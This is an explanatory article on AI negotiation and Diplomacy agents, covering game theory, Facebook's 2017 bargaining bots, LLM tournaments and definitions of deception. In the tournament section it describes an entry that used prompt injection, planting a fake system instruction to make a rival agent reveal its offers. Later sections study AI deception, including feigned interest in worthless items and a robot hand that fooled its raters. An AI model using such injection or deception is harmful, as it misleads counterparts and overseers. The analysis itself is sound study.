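# AI Agents in Negotiation and Diplomacy as Tests of Mixed-Motive Strategic Competence

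## Games with both shared and opposed interests

AI agents for negotiation and diplomacy are programs that bargain, form alliances and exchange promises with people or other programs. Since 2017, researchers have built them mainly to haggle over a small set of goods or to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies but promises are not binding. The best known, CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy with people in written English. Commentators have taken such agents as evidence that AI can cooperate, persuade, keep its word or deceive. These are separate abilities, and a high score in a game does not show which of them produced it.

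Both settings are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he remarked that English has "partners" for people whose interests coincide and "opponents" for people whose interests clash, but no good word for the two sides in a strike, a war or a negotiation (Schelling, 1980).

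*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a range of games from pure common interest to pure conflict. In games of pure common interest, a gain for one player is always a gain for the others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives the card game Hanabi as an example. Games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, are called *zero-sum* because whatever one side gains the other side loses. Everything in between is mixed. If two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the large majority contain some common interest. AI research nevertheless concentrated on pure conflict, which is rare. Dafoe and colleagues, using keywords as a rough proxy, found that machine-learning papers directed 10 to 15 percent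 of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

### Why self-play works against opponents and not with partners

Part of the attraction is mathematical. Suppose one player picks actions with probabilities $x$, the other with probabilities $y$, and a matrix $A$ lists what the first player wins, and the second loses, for each pair of actions. The minimax theorem, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state it, is

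$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}Ay = \min_y \max_x x^{T}Ay = V$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against the most damaging reply. The middle is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Since the two are equal, each player has a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that guarantees its share whatever the other player does. In a balanced game, a player using such a policy does not lose on average to any opponent.

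An agent can find this policy through self-play, in which it trains against copies of itself. Each copy is rewarded for making the agent lose, so it soon learns to exploit any weakness in the agent's play, and further training removes that weakness. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, outside perfect-information games such as chess, plain self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays the best response to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Algorithms that average over all earlier rounds avoid this cycle and settle on playing each move a third of the time. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that, with a sound algorithm and enough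 computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game without learning from human games.

The guarantee no longer holds when an agent has partners, and a card puzzle of Schelling's helps to explain why. One person names a card from a deck of fifty-two and another tries to guess it. If the first person wants the guess to fail, the best strategy is to choose at random, since no guesser can then beat odds of one in fifty-two. If both want the guess to succeed, choosing at random defeats their purpose, and they need a shared idea of which card stands out. Two copies of a self-trained agent might settle on the seven of clubs and succeed every time. A human partner who expects the ace of spades will miss, and more computing power does not help, because nothing in the rules favours one card over the other. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues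 note that an agent that learned to talk only with its own copies would almost certainly not arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the CICERO paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that a self-trained agent played badly among people even in Diplomacy without messages.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954. Each player leads one of seven European powers on the eve of the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the board has 34 *supply centers*, marked provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and the others with three each, and the remaining 12 start unowned. A player who holds 18 wins, but the surviving players can instead agree to a draw. The only element of chance is the drawing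 of lots for powers.

Each turn begins with talks, normally fifteen minutes long, which players can hold privately in any groups they like. They may say anything, and even written agreements are not binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all orders are revealed at once.

All units have the same strength, and a province holds only one. If Germany orders an army from Berlin to Silesia and Russia orders one there from Warsaw, neither moves. A lone attacker also cannot dislodge a lone defender. With a *support order*, a unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence. If a French army in Gascony supports a French army advancing from Marseilles into Burgundy, the attack has twice the strength of the German army in Burgundy, which has to retreat. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, which is why so much of the bargaining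 concerns support.

Support fails unless the order matches the move exactly, so an order supporting an advance from Munich to Silesia has no effect if the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead. An attack on the supporting unit from a province other than Silesia also cancels the support. After every second turn, players count their centers and add or remove units to match, so capturing a center soon gives the captor one more unit and the loser one fewer. Even the rulebook's illustration of a blocked move involves a lie. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but then orders it to stay, which blocks the German units lined up behind it.

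Researchers distinguish *full-press* Diplomacy, with free private messages, from *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players can signal only through their moves.

### Two neighbours

In Diplomacy, two neighbouring powers might agree to help each other against third parties. If each supports the other's advance, each gains one center. But an army that supports a neighbour's advance is not guarding its own home. A player who takes the support and also marches into the neighbour's territory gains two centers, while the neighbour loses one and gets no help. If both attack, equal forces block each other and neither gains. These numbers are simplified, and on a real board they change with the position.

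| | B supports | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports** | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
| **A attacks** | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B supports, A earns 2 by attacking and 1 by supporting. If B attacks, A earns 0 by attacking and loses 1 by supporting. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Two players who look no further than this turn will therefore both attack and get nothing, although mutual support would have given each a center. Game theorists call this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*. Hughes and colleagues separate two motives that can drive such a dilemma, and the neighbours have both: greed, when attacking a supporter earns more than returning the support (2 against 1), and fear, when attacking is better than being the only one to give support (0 against −1).

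An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Mutual attack by the two neighbours is not Pareto optimal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto optimal. The standard is weak, though, because an agent may meet it reliably and still be treacherous. A successful betrayal is Pareto optimal, since every alternative that would help the victim would leave the betrayer worse off.

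Messages that bind nobody and do not themselves change any player's payoffs, such as promises in Diplomacy, are called *cheap talk*. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a Nobel Prize background paper, gives the contrasting example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. This changes the game, because he can no longer retreat and the enemy knows it. Nothing a Diplomacy player says can have such an effect. Talk is still useful, because support orders must match the moves they support, so even loyal allies have to tell each other their plans.

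Repetition gives players some reason to keep their promises. Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future agreements worth more than the momentary gain. Suppose that after each turn the neighbours face the same choice again with probability $\delta$, and that each supports the other until the first betrayal and attacks ever after. Steady support yields an average of $1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\delta)$ centers, while betrayal yields 2 at once and nothing later. Support is therefore at least as good as betrayal when $1/(1-\delta) \geq 2$, or $\delta \geq 1/2$.

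Diplomacy departs from this model in two ways that favour the traitor. Betrayal shifts the balance of forces, leaving the victim with fewer units to retaliate with. The game also ends when a player reaches 18 centers, which only one player can do, and as that point approaches, players have less future cooperation to lose. A good player may therefore keep an agreement for years of game time and break it once, at the right moment.

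The five rivals see the attack when the players reveal their orders, and may conclude that the attacker is a bad partner. But they may not have heard the private promise that came before it, and the victim's complaint is itself cheap talk. The rivals are also alternative partners for the victim and for anyone tempted to leave the alliance. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) stresses that the choice of whom to cooperate with is crucial in a game with more than two players. The rivals also have a strong reason to break the alliance up, because once the neutral centers are gone, any center the alliance gains is one they lose.

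*Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) describes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game. Under a common scoring system for draws, each player's score is the square of their supply center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so the scores always add up to one. The game is still mixed-motive because, with three or more players, two of them can gain jointly at the others' expense. The minimax theorem's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to games with more players, so no policy is safe against every combination of opponents who might team up.

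Learning programs do not find such alliances by themselves. Hughes and colleagues studied a three-player game in which anyone whose choice differs from that of the other two loses outright. One player always makes the same choice. The other two could both choose the opposite and take half the winnings each. Instead, agents that learned independently, by gradually adjusting their policies toward higher reward, learned to copy the first player and got a third each. In a toy model of economic competition, the researchers got better results by letting agents sign enforceable contracts, which Diplomacy players cannot do.

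### The abilities under test

*Strategic competence* here means skill at getting good outcomes when they depend on others' choices. In the game of the two neighbours, it consists of at least seven abilities.

| Ability | What it involves for one of the neighbours |
|---|---|
| Valuing outcomes | Judging whether a second center now is worth a hostile neighbour later |
| Predicting others | Estimating how likely the neighbour is to attack this turn |
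| Persuading | Getting the neighbour to drop a planned move and make the suggested one |
| Forming alliances | Choosing a partner among six and sustaining help that benefits both |
| Keeping promises | Making the move one has announced |
| Deceiving | Causing a false belief in order to gain by it, through a lie, a misleading truth or silence |
| Detecting deception | Telling sincere announcements from false ones |

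An agent can be strong in one row and weak in another. For example, a program that evaluates positions very well may win without persuading anyone. The rows about honesty also cover more than one measure. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *broken commitment*, a stated move that the speaker then does not make, from a *lie*, a statement the speaker believes is false when making it. Either can occur without the other, as when a player sincerely states a move but changes plans after the talks, or lies about what Turkey said. A low rate of broken commitments may reflect either a design that favours honesty or an inability to exploit trust.

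Programs negotiated by hand-written rules long before learning agents appeared. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's Diplomat, from the late 1980s, was structured like a wartime government. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes a "Prime Minister" that handled all communication and consulted other parts of the program before replying. From 2002, the DAIDE message language gave such programs a fixed syntax for proposing alliances and moves. In the 2017 negotiation contest for which Tan built an agent, the software carried out every agreed deal, so the contest did not test whether programs would keep their agreements or could predict whether others would.

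## Bargaining over a fixed set of goods

Bargaining over a few goods lacks most of what makes Diplomacy difficult. There are only two players, with no rivals watching, and the software carries out whatever they agree to, so neither can break a deal. Each player still has to find a division that suits both sides and get a good share of the goods.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots at Facebook's AI laboratory to bargain in ordinary English. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and divide them by exchanging typed messages. Each player has a private value for each kind of item, and the whole set is always worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. When one player declares a deal, both separately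 enter who gets what, and if their entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns, a player may end the talks without a deal, in which case both score 0.

In one conversation, a person and a bot had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the person and 6 to the bot, the hat 1 and 4, and each ball 2 and 0. The person demanded the book and offered everything else, which would have given the person 3 points and the bot 4. The bot insisted on the book and the hat, so the person took the balls, and the person scored 6 and the bot 10. Both did better than under the person's proposal because they valued the items differently.

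Negotiation researchers therefore separate *value creation* from *value claiming*. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests based on business-school exercises, defines both in terms of surplus, which is what a player gets from a deal beyond what they would get by walking away. Value created is the sum of the two players' surpluses, and value claimed is one player's share of that sum. Walking away scores 0 in the Facebook game, so a player's surplus is their score. The person's proposal would have created 7 points. The final deal created 16, of which the bot claimed 10. Many studies also count how often talks end in a deal, and an agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

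### How the bots learned

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 conversations between pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The conversations covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the researchers set aside 252 of these for testing. The workers reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time, and 76.9 percent of their deals were Pareto optimal.

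The simplest bot imitates these workers. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running numerical summary of it. It takes six numbers as input, the count and value of each kind of item, and learns to predict each word of the human conversations and then the final division. On its turn, it samples one word at a time from its predictions until it produces an end-of-turn marker.

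This bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, partly because there are few ways to phrase an acceptance and many ways to phrase a counteroffer. A given acceptance is therefore often more probable than any given counteroffer, even when the counteroffer would lead to a better deal.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program toward behaviour that earns reward. A learning copy of the imitation bot bargained with a second copy that stayed fixed. After each conversation, the learner made its own words more probable if it had scored above its running average, and less probable if it had scored below. The size of the adjustment for the word at position $t$ depended on

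$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the learner's score, $\mu$ its running average, $T$ the length of the conversation and $\gamma = 0.95$. Later words get more of the credit: a word twenty places before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. The training used 4,086 simulated conversations, with one step of ordinary imitation after every four steps of reinforcement learning.

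The other remedy, *rollouts*, changes how the bot chooses a reply and needs no further training. The network predicts both players' words, so it can play a conversation through to the end by itself. At each turn the bot drafts 10 candidate replies, simulates 5 complete continuations of each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. The estimated value of a reply $u$ is

$$R(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\,p(o_s \mid x_s)$$

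Here $x_s$ is a simulated conversation, $o_s$ the division it leads to, $r(o_s)$ the bot's points from that division, and $p(o_s \mid x_s)$ the probability the network gives to that division after that conversation. The last factor gives less weight to unclear conversations, because the two sides might then enter different deals and both get nothing.

### What hard bargaining earned

The researchers tested four versions on Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partner was another person, and few seemed to realize this was false.

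| Bot | Talks ending in a deal | Points per deal (bot, human) | Points per conversation (bot, human) | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2, 7.6 | 4.7, 5.8 | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4, 7.5 | 4.3, 5.0 | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 7.1, 7.4 | 5.2, 5.4 | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 57.2% | 8.0, 7.1 | 4.6, 4.2 | 82.4% |

The bot that combined both remedies bargained hardest. It averaged 8.0 points per deal but reached a deal in only 57.2 percent of its conversations. Because failed talks earn nothing, it averaged about 4.6 points per conversation, compared with 5.2 for the bot with rollouts alone. At 8.0 points per deal, it would have needed a deal in 65 percent of its conversations to match that average.

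It was nevertheless the only version to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. Its lead came from leaving its partners with less, and two of the three softer bots earned more than it did. Because the game was not zero-sum, a bot could score below its partners and still do better than the other bots. The imitation bot averaged 4.7 despite trailing its partners by more than a point. The bot that used rollouts alone had the highest average of the four, though it scored slightly less than its partners.

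The comparison of value created also depends on whether failed talks are included. In completed deals, the two sides together got 15.1 points with the hardest bargainer and 13.8 with the imitation bot. Over all conversations, they got 8.8 with the hardest bargainer and 10.5 with the imitation bot. Some of the hardest bargainer's lead in completed deals may be due to selection, because talks that reach a deal despite hard bargaining are probably those in which the two players happened to want different things.

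The trouble came from the partner used in training. Against the imitation bot, the hardest bargainer reached a deal 94.4 percent of the time and won by 8.3 to 4.2. The imitation bot gave in easily, and it was also the opponent in reinforcement learning and, in effect, the simulated partner in the rollouts. Repeating a demand in new words worked well on it, but people often walked away with 0 instead of giving in. They also found it frustrating when the bot opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counteroffer. The bots also asked for worthless items first and then conceded them, which worked in some conversations. Self-play's weakness with human partners therefore appears even in this small game, with a bot that had learned its English from people.

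The workers' pay may have made refusal easier. In the conversations collected for training, they earned 15 cents per conversation, plus a 5-cent bonus only for a maximal score. If the tests paid the same, a worker who turned down a 4-point deal lost points but no money. People with more at stake might walk away less often, so 57.2 percent is not a general estimate of how people respond to a stubborn machine.

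### The frozen partner and the invented language

Lewis and colleagues kept one of the two copies fixed because the bots' messages drifted away from human language when both were learning. The reward depended only on the final division, so it did not favour English. Two bots that adjust to each other can use any string of words, as long as each has learned to respond to it usefully. A fixed partner that has learned only from people's messages keeps the learner close to English, as do the regular imitation steps. The drift resembles Schelling's card puzzle, in which two copies of an agent can settle on a choice that no outsider would guess.

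Press coverage of this grew much more dramatic over time. In June 2017, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers had to tweak their model. By 1 August, there were headlines like The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting' in their own language* (2017). Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) traces how the story grew and notes that the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, criticised the coverage in a post on 31 July.

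Facebook did stop the drifting conversations. According to The Independent, Mike Lewis explained the decision by saying that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". A company spokesperson told eWEEK, for its article *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers had not set out to study the invented language and that the system was an experiment, not a product. The episode is evidence that a reward can omit something researchers want, in this case language people can understand, and not that the bots were hiding anything or had escaped control.

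### Warm and ruthless instructions

The 2017 bots could talk only about books, hats and balls. A general-purpose language model can bargain without special training, given a written instruction, or *prompt*, that describes the goods and the goal. Researchers can therefore compare prompts as well as models.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for AI agents in a tournament, which produced 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three settings. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, which is a zero-sum problem. In the other two, a landlord and a tenant, and a recruiter and a job candidate, negotiated contracts with several terms, where each side could give way on what mattered less to it. The scoring covered value claimed,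 value created, the impression left on the other side, and the number of turns.

The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents were friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, dominant agents forcefully pressed their own, and an agent could be both. Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more points and created more value. They earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal, so their advantage came from reaching agreement more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal but deadlocked more often.

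The trade-off seen in 2017 also appears when programs negotiate with each other. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it claimed little value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then extract as much value as possible, and it did well at both. In the price negotiations, however, dominant agents claimed more value even with deadlocks included.

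Hard bargaining can also succeed when the bargainer loses little from a refusal. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents into the same trading game. The statistical agents gained the most surplus, even though others frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar totals, with the models trading more conservatively. The statistical agents' accepted proposals more than made up for the rejected ones, unlike in *Deal or No Deal?*, where a walkout ended the only negotiation.

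The tournament's result about warmth is a correlation. Participants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may have been better negotiators in other ways. AI agents rated the impression each agent left, although in a check their ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58). Each negotiation was a single encounter, so the study does not show whether warmth builds trust over time or whether an agent that presses its partners hard for concessions does worse with them later.

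An agent can also score high on value claimed without bargaining skill. One of the best entries on that measure, "Inject+Voss", sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list its offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This is *prompt injection*, which means planting commands in text that a language model reads. The trick exploited a weakness in the software and would fool few people. The entry ranked near the bottom for the impression it left. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims, the weight of each issue and its walkaway point in writing before every negotiation.

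### Stronger models against weaker ones

When buyers and sellers both use agents, the price may depend on how good each agent is. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real electronics products, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost. Only the price was negotiable, so the main score, the discount from the retail price, measures value claimed.

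The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the strong agent. They compared prices only in the 39 cases that every pairing settled. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1 percent. When it bought from the much older GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.4 percent and the average price was 14.1 percent lower. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid up to about 2 percent more. Because the seller's costs stayed the same, its profit must have fallen by a larger share than the 14 percent drop in earnings the researchers describe. The average price was over a million dollars, so the most expensive goods dominate these averages.

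Comparing whole records also takes failed talks into account. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, closed many sales but made little profit on each. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and made 13 times the total profit of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest on price in both roles, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget.

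When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, no acceptable deal exists and a competent agent should refuse, so a high deal rate was not always desirable. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison sold below cost in nearly a fifth of those cases. It also exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 percent of cases overall. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone that bargained the price down to $900 and bought it. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller what they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

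Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen family got better prices than smaller ones. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared people with four language models, found instead that more capable models did not bargain better. People adjusted to the situation, while the models kept to extreme positions whatever their bargaining power. In one of the paper's house sales, the seller is told that there is a recession and the house must be sold, while the buyer has other houses to choose from. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 is acceptable to both, and a seller in such a weak position should expect to end near the bottom of that range. GPT-4.1-nano, playing the seller, still opened near the top.

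Both findings can hold to some extent, because a model may get better prices than a weaker one without responding sensibly to its own position. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, and the smaller or older models in both studies are a poor guide to them.

### Making the deal larger

Price haggling cannot show whether an agent creates value, since the total is fixed. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a problem in which the total varies. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity $q$ and a payment $T$. Only the buyer knows whether demand $D$ will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. Their expected profits are

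$$\pi_{\text{buyer}} = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T, \qquad \pi_{\text{seller}} = T - 30q$$

The payment cancels out when the two sides' profits are added, so it only divides the total profit, while the quantity determines how much there is. An extra unit costs 30 and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth producing if the chance of selling it is above one half. The best order is therefore about 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Buyers have a reason to understate demand to pay less, which can make the order too small.

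One study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In its main comparison, 98.9 percent of the talks ended in agreement, and the talks produced 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint profit. The most capable models reached 98.9 percent of that maximum and the weakest group 91.0 percent. In the weakest group, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, even though both agents had been instructed to reject such offers. None did for the flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

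Liang and Xu conclude that capability mainly determines how much value the agents create, and that the provider better predicts who gets it. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model claimed slightly more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. Between companies, however, stronger models did not reliably claim more. Alibaba's flagship was nearly as good as the others at creating value but kept only 27 percent when selling to a rival's model.

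Liang and Xu found that the models took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, compared with 1.25 in *equilibrium*. In equilibrium, each side uses the strategy that does best against the other's and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. The prompts gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of a profit's value that remains after each round of delay. Applying this discount lowers the models' joint profit from 95.4 to 66.2 percent of the maximum. The loss is partly an artefact of the set-up, because a round between programs takes seconds and such a short delay may barely reduce a deal's real value.

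*PieArena*, unlike these tournaments, pits models against people, in this case business students at the end of a negotiation course. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 claimed 60.3 percent of the surplus across 68 sessions. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so any advantage of that role would have raised its share. In a job negotiation with several terms, the students and GPT-5 took turns in the two roles, and the students had just been coached on that kind of problem. GPT-5 got 46.2 percent over 40 sessions, and the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance.

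*PieArena* measured value creation separately in another job negotiation, pairing students with students and each model with a copy of itself. The 23 student pairs achieved 87.4 percent of the maximum surplus, and pairs of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent. Some other models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0 percent. With added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, no model remained significantly below the students. Because the models negotiated only with their own copies, these results don't show whether they can find joint gains with people, which the Facebook bots failed to do.

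### TradeWar: deals that have consequences

In all these studies the score is final once the two sides agree. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) instead scores a deal by what happens after it takes effect. Six simulated countries negotiate once a year for five years over tariffs and over the share of their imports that each supplier gets. The program checks that the agreed terms are possible and then carries them out quarter by quarter. If a country gives one supplier 30 percent of its imports of a product, the other suppliers divide the remaining 70 percent. If buyers together order more than an exporter can produce, each gets only part of its order. A two-country deal can therefore hurt a third country, or deliver much less than the two sides agreed.

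In each of 100 games, one type of agent ran three countries and another type ran the other three. The main score, the Economic Health Index, combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and how far a country has met its trade targets. It measures how well an agent's own countries do, so it mixes value created with value claimed. Kong and colleagues also report how often talks ended in an accepted proposal.

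| Agent | Agreement rate | Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, uses the same language model and adds profiles of the other countries, a planning step and a review of how earlier deals turned out. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor stand-in for value. Their table supports this only in part, because both measures rank the five agents in the same order, though the gaps between agents differ in size. The plain language model agreed more than twice as often as the hand-written rules and scored 10 points higher on the index, while TACTIC scored nearly 12 points above the plain model with only a modest rise in agreements.

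A second experiment gives better evidence that learning from consequences helps. Over 20 successive games against a fixed opponent, a version of TACTIC with no memory between games finished at 65.2. The full version, which kept its records of past deals, started at the same level and finished at 73.2. It also lost less than the simpler language-model agents when the researchers halved an energy exporter's capacity.

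Kong and colleagues designed both the agent and the test, and they acknowledge that TACTIC's advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining with immediate feedback. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that was the least efficient of the nine models in Liang and Xu's experiments. A current model might predict the shortages that GPT-4o-mini failed to predict, without learning about them from earlier games.

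## When a bargaining tactic counts as deception

Facebook's 2017 bots sometimes asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave them up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without any explicit human design. Whether they were right depends partly on the definition of deception, which philosophers disagree about.

Deception broadly means causing a false belief to gain by it, and a bargainer can try to do this in several ways. Suppose a woman selling a used car would accept $5,000, has no other buyer, and knows the gearbox is failing.

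| Tactic | What it means | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Saying what one believes is false so that the listener will believe it | Says she cannot go below $6,000 |
| Misleading | Saying something true that invites a false conclusion | Asked about the gearbox, replies truthfully that she drove to the coast last week without trouble |
| Bluffing | Acting as if one's position were stronger than it is, to make the other side give way | Picks up her keys and walks off |
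| Omission | Keeping back a fact so that a false belief survives | Never mentions the gearbox |
| Indifference to truth | Saying whatever helps, without caring whether it is true | Says the car has never been in an accident, though she has never checked |

The table uses the traditional definition of lying. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) also quotes a broader one from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who holds that lying is just asserting what one does not believe. By that definition, the claim about accidents is a lie too, because the seller has no belief about it either way.

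A spoken bluff is often a lie. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that some models, most noticeably OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternatives they could turn to if the talks failed. A player can also bluff without words. Park and colleagues describe how the poker program Pluribus, without the best cards, made the kind of large bet that usually means a strong hand, and the other players folded. Bluffs fail to deceive when the listener expects them. For example, a buyer who assumes that every seller overstates her lowest price may form no false belief.

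### Whether deception requires an intention

Park and colleagues say a system deceives if it systematically causes others to form false beliefs, as a means to something other than telling the truth. They chose this definition to avoid settling whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. In one of their examples, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the approval of people watching through a camera as the reward. The hand never touched the ball, but learned to hover between it and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The program did not need to know that anyone was watching, because the viewers' approval was enough to reinforce the behaviour.

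Other definitions of deception require intention. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues hold that a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They define intention in terms of behaviour, so the definition can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting, so that another action would have been just as good if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

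The two approaches differ on whether a language model deceives when it repeats a common myth, such as that knuckle-cracking may cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model aims to imitate human text rather than tell the truth, though they acknowledge others may disagree. Under an intention-based definition, the answer is a mistake if the model has no aim that the false belief would serve.

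Bargaining nearly always meets one part of the behavioural definition of deception, because almost everything a bargainer says serves an outcome other than truth, a better deal. To call a tactic deceptive, one must still show that the messages systematically cause false beliefs.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses a behavioural definition of deception in general but sets a higher standard for what it calls *strategic deception*, which requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and chooses its words for that reason.

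### The bot that asked for the books

Lewis and colleagues illustrate their claim with a conversation between a person and the bot that bargained hardest, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts. The two had to divide four books, two hats and a ball.

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Points for the bot** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Points for the person** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

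The bot first offered the ball in return for everything else, which would have given the bot 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The bot then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed and scored 6. The bot still scored 10, because the books it gave up were worth nothing to it.

The bot made no false statement in this exchange. Its first message was an offer, and its second was accurate, since the hats were all it needed. The person made the only plainly false statement, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. If the bot deceived anyone, it was by implying that it wanted the books.

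The case for deception rests on three claims:

1. The bot asked for items that were worthless to it.
2. Asking for them raised its reward.
3. It asked for them because its partner would come to believe, falsely, that it wanted them.

The transcript shows only that the bot asked for worthless items. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they do not say how often it happened, whether it improved the bot's score, or how often the plain imitation bot did the same. If the people in the training conversations often opened by asking for more than they needed, a bot that copied them would do so too, without having learned any tactic from its rewards.

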